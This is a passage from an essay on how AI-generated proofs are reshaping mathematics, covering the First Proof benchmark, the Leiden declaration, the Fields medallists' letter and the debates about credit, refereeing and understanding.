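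Tao predicts that proofs will pile up at every stage after the first. Suppose a field's journals can referee 100 papers a month and receive 90, so the queue stays short. If AI raises submissions to 300 a month, the queue grows by 200 a month, and after a year it holds 2,400 papers, or two years of refereeing. Rewarding authors for more papers would only lengthen the queue. Tao therefore wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and canonicalization.

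He also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper attribution. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, "even if it has been formally verified". By this rule, Alpöge could not have published his proof in November, since he had not mastered large parts of it.

On the formal view this is a mistake, because it withholds the word "complete" from a proof that has no gaps. The rule makes more sense as a way to ration referees' time. People who need the theorem can still use it if it is recorded elsewhere, and Tao's own list of new infrastructure includes a registry of formalized proofs.

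### What First Proof measured

Tao offers little evidence about what AI can do, but he cites the second batch of First Proof, which academics ran in the spring of 2026. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians contributed ten problems from their research. They had solved each one in at most eight pages and had not published the solution anywhere. The organizers ran four AI systems on the problems for up to 24 hours without human help. Two or three experts then refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it.

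Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Jiang and colleagues caution that this total combines four systems. But the best single system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The organizers had chosen problems that several public models failed to solve in a preliminary test.

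The results varied widely by problem. One system answered a question about random processes with a new method that impressed the referees. The people who contributed the question had needed four to five weeks to answer it. No system made substantial progress on another problem, which was in metric geometry.

A third problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had proved how short a paper Möbius band can be. To make one, we give a strip of paper a half twist and join its ends. Schwartz showed that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he restated the question in terms of stretched and squeezed triangles, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. Three systems solved the new version, all by translating his old proof. Several solutions reused his terminology and even the letters he used as labels, but did not cite his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues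 remark that a human author who did this would be accused of plagiarism.

These solutions could still pass, because the referees were told not to fail a correct, comprehensible solution for bad exposition or citations. The figure of seven out of ten therefore measures AI's progress toward the second of Tao's goals, but is little evidence about the later ones. Citations have improved since. In the October round, experts judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's, according to First Proof (2026). Each problem in that round was solved correctly by at least one system.

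First Proof took unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic and used some of the money for referees' research grants. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, calls it absurd for companies to fund a neutral test of their own products. Anonymous refereeing makes it difficult to favor one company, but it does not address the broader worry that the companies are paying mathematicians to measure the skill their systems are best at. Abouzaid and colleagues say that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things, but that they have no concrete proposal for testing it.

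### Credit for theorems, work on definitions

Mathematicians have had the same difficulty in judging each other. In April 2026, David Bessis argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the profession had always given its members credit for theorems, although the harder and more valuable work was often something other than proving them. Bessis left research over 15 years ago to found a machine-learning company.

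He uses his own career as evidence. In a preprint that he never submitted to a journal, he introduced a new framework for part of group theory. Once he had the right definitions, the main theorem took only a few pages to prove. He later used one of those definitions as the key ingredient in a proof of a well-known conjecture, and that proof made his name. He calls the David who proved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the one who wrote the definitions.

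Peter Scholze reports a similar experience in a passage that Bessis quotes. He says that the essential difficulty in one of his major papers was finding the definitions, not the proofs, and that it took years. But he adds that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, because mathematicians need the right problem to see which concept is missing. Finding definitions is therefore hard to separate from solving problems, and a profession that stopped caring about problems would probably produce worse definitions.

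Bessis concedes that the old rule had advantages. A solution to a conjecture is hard to fake, which limited favoritism, and it used to be good evidence that the solver had found a new idea. He thinks AI breaks this connection because it can draw on what he calls the Overhang, the results obtainable by combining ideas already in the literature. A mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions. The unit distance disproof, which borrowed a construction from the 1960s, looks like an example.

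Credit for being first can also stop useful work. On the last slide of a talk, Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem, but he never wrote it up. Because he had claimed it, nobody else had an incentive to write it up either, which is how Jaffe and Quinn said dead areas form. He thinks Math Inc. did something similar by finishing the sphere-packing formalization, because it took the credit and left no reward for cleaning up the code. The formalization expert Patrick Massot feared that companies would turn the whole area into "a giant radioactive wasteland".

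Bessis expected formal mathematics to split into two layers as a result. One would be Mathlib, which people can read and reuse. The other, which he called "Mathslop", would hold results known to be correct through proofs no human has understood. He also imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he did not expect exactly that. It took seven months and 17 million lines. In *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), he recalls rereading this passage in November while preparing a talk he gave in Paris two days before Alpöge's announcement.

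The forecast of two layers has held up so far, but the boundary between them may move. In April Bessis rated AI's ability to tidy up formal proofs at barely above zero. The shortened Riemann proof suggests that this is no longer true. If such rewriting becomes easy, proofs could start in the unreadable layer and move to the readable one, though somebody would still have to decide which proofs are worth rewriting.

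Bessis proposed a ten-level scale of mathematical automation, like the one for self-driving cars, to stop the public from mistaking high test scores for the end of mathematics. A perfect score on First Proof might count as level three. Such a scale would have to include judgments about concepts and theories, so it would be open to the favoritism that crediting people for theorems was meant to prevent.

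### Two declarations

Mathematicians have also tried to state their values collectively. The first major attempt was the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published on 2 June 2026. A working group of 17 people drafted it over eight months after a workshop in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), Michael Harris, who co-wrote the declaration, explains that he and others were worried about industry publicity that distorted what mathematics is for and that journalists repeated uncritically.

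Most of the working group's 23 recommendations are practical. Authors should disclose the tools they use, make papers easier to referee, provide formal proofs where feasible, and take special care to find and credit earlier work, because AI systems are bad at this. Only humans should get credit and bear responsibility. The group also objected that companies sell the resulting models for purposes that include warfare and mass surveillance, as The Next Web (2026) reports.

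The second declaration was quicker and angrier. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 Fields medallists, including Scholze, Viazovska and Tao, released *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (posted by Tao, 2026). They wrote that using problems as AI benchmarks harms mathematics, because a solved problem was valuable as a sign of new insight, which a community would then spend years discussing and simplifying. They warned that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas."

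The medallists also complained about rushed announcements that left no time to write up results properly or cite other people's work. They did not ask mathematicians to give up AI. They thought it could improve understanding, but wrote that this will depend largely on the people who control it. More than 7,000 others had signed within a week.

### Objections to the medallists

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agreed that mathematics was in a crisis but did not sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, first gives an example that supports the letter. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by asking why the difference between successive cubes is never a cube. He took differences, and then differences of those:

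- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
- Third differences: 6, 6

He found that the difference table for *n*th powers always ends in a constant row of *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This didn't help him with Fermat, but years later he understood polynomials much better because he had played with the pattern himself.

Gowers objects mainly to the claim that understanding is the primary goal. He sees a spectrum from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want above all to understand, and value problems as a means. He thinks having both has been good for mathematics, and he did not want to tell a large part of the profession, including himself, that their temperament was wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never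 paid him.

Gowers's spectrum is different from the two views of mathematics, though it is easy to confuse them. On the formal view, a problem needs to be settled, and it does not matter who settles it. Gowers's problem solvers want to solve problems themselves, so an AI system that solves everything first may hurt them more than anyone else.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation and later to computer-assisted proofs, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and compares solving famous problems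 to finding longitude at sea, which once took great ingenuity and now takes a GPS receiver.

The historical account is accurate, but it shows only that people came to accept new ways of understanding. The Riemann proof has so far given them very little understanding of any kind. The comparison with longitude applies only to people who need a theorem to do something else, as sailors needed to know their position.

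Other critics thought the medallists were blaming companies for the profession's own habits. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that departments count papers and citations. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, adds that the profession has not nurtured its students and ideas with the great care the medallists describe.

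An earlier petition warned that mathematicians may be "forced" to abandon a project when an AI system proves the same result first, whatever insight their own approach would have brought. In *Only Anatevka*, Sussman (2026), a postdoctoral researcher at Northwestern University, asks who is forcing them. They would be free to finish, but would give up because a second proof earns little credit, even though on the understanding view it might be the more valuable of the two.

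### Judging people by what they understand

If papers stop showing what their authors can do, employers will need other evidence of ability. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect an end to what they call the "ownership culture", in which a mathematician's standing depends on priority and a list of publications. They observe that a language model can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. They want departments to look for deep understanding, judgment and vision, and to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and collaborative work when they hire people or train graduate students.

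Etingof and Gerovitch are enthusiastic about AI and propose research labs in which groups of people think together and check what AI produces. Weinreich wants mathematicians to refuse to use AI, but his proposal for credit is similar to theirs. He starts from an experiment in which Ronnie Cheng gave an AI system the problem from Cheng's own unreleased paper, and the system wrote an equivalent proof. Weinreich thinks that papers mattered because they certified that somebody had done the thinking, and that they no longer certify this. He would therefore replace authorship with "co-ownership", which anyone could claim, even after publication, by showing the command of a work that we now expect of its author.

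Tao's rule about expert-level talks is similar, but Weinreich scorns Tao's hope that digesting AI proofs will bring prestige. He thinks checking thousands of them sounds boring. He also notes that Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample relied on AI, and compares mathematicians in that position to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters by passing each one's moves to the other. The comparison seems unfair to Tao because the novice could not say anything about the game, whereas Tao could state the idea and say which part still lacked a satisfactory explanation.

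All these proposals are open to bias, because a committee that judges understanding in person will tend to favor people who speak well, share its tastes or come from departments it knows. The QED group wanted machine-checked proofs partly to get rid of such influences. The proposals also take a lot of time. Weinreich notes that explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course, though he expects mathematicians to have the time if they no longer write papers. Departments could reduce the bias by setting candidates the same task, such as explaining an unfamiliar AI proof and answering questions about it.

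### Which disagreements are about mathematics

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford admits that he fears for mathematicians' jobs, including his own, but complains that many statements mix up this fear with the aim of research. One way to separate them is to imagine that the results of 2026 had come from a public institute that had no military customers, cited everybody properly and never rushed an announcement, and that every mathematician had a secure job.

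Most of the complaints about companies would then disappear. People who hold either view can object to missing citations and hasty publicity, and both declarations could have included these objections whatever mathematics is for. Such complaints are also the easiest to act on. Weinreich mentions that nine leading mathematicians set up a group on 21 September to advise companies on these issues.

Gowers rejects the Leiden declaration's rule that only humans can be authors. If an AI system one day finds a problem in the literature, solves it and formalizes the solution, he argues, there will be nothing left for a human to take credit for. Harris reports in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, that Hales declined to endorse the declaration on the same grounds. One can agree with them and still think, as Gowers appears to, that the human who later explains the proof deserves more credit than the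 system. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that he has proposed crediting people who explain and integrate machine results over those who generate them.

Jobs are also a separate matter, but the two views suggest different arguments for keeping them. On the formal view, mathematics needs experts to write definitions and check that statements match their intended meaning, and it would need fewer of them if AI became reliable at this. On the understanding view, some people must understand mathematics however good the machines get, though this doesn't settle how many a government should pay for.

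Even if the institute behaved perfectly, Duminil-Copin's worry about cutting out the work people learn from would still be a reason for it to slow down, while someone who holds the formal view would want it to speed up. The same difference explains why Tao calls an unexplained proof incomplete while others call it finished, and why Bessis says "Mathslop" about what the QED group might have seen as the library it wanted. Juhász takes a position in between, wanting to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

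*On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (Runge, 2026) proposes a separate institution for each view. A "Mathematical Universal Machine" would keep track of progress, and publications would exist mainly to help people understand. This could end many arguments about whether an unread proof counts, since it would count as progress in the machine but would not merit publication. But a university with one post to fill would still have to choose between a candidate who had added a thousand theorems to the machine and one who had explained a single theorem well.
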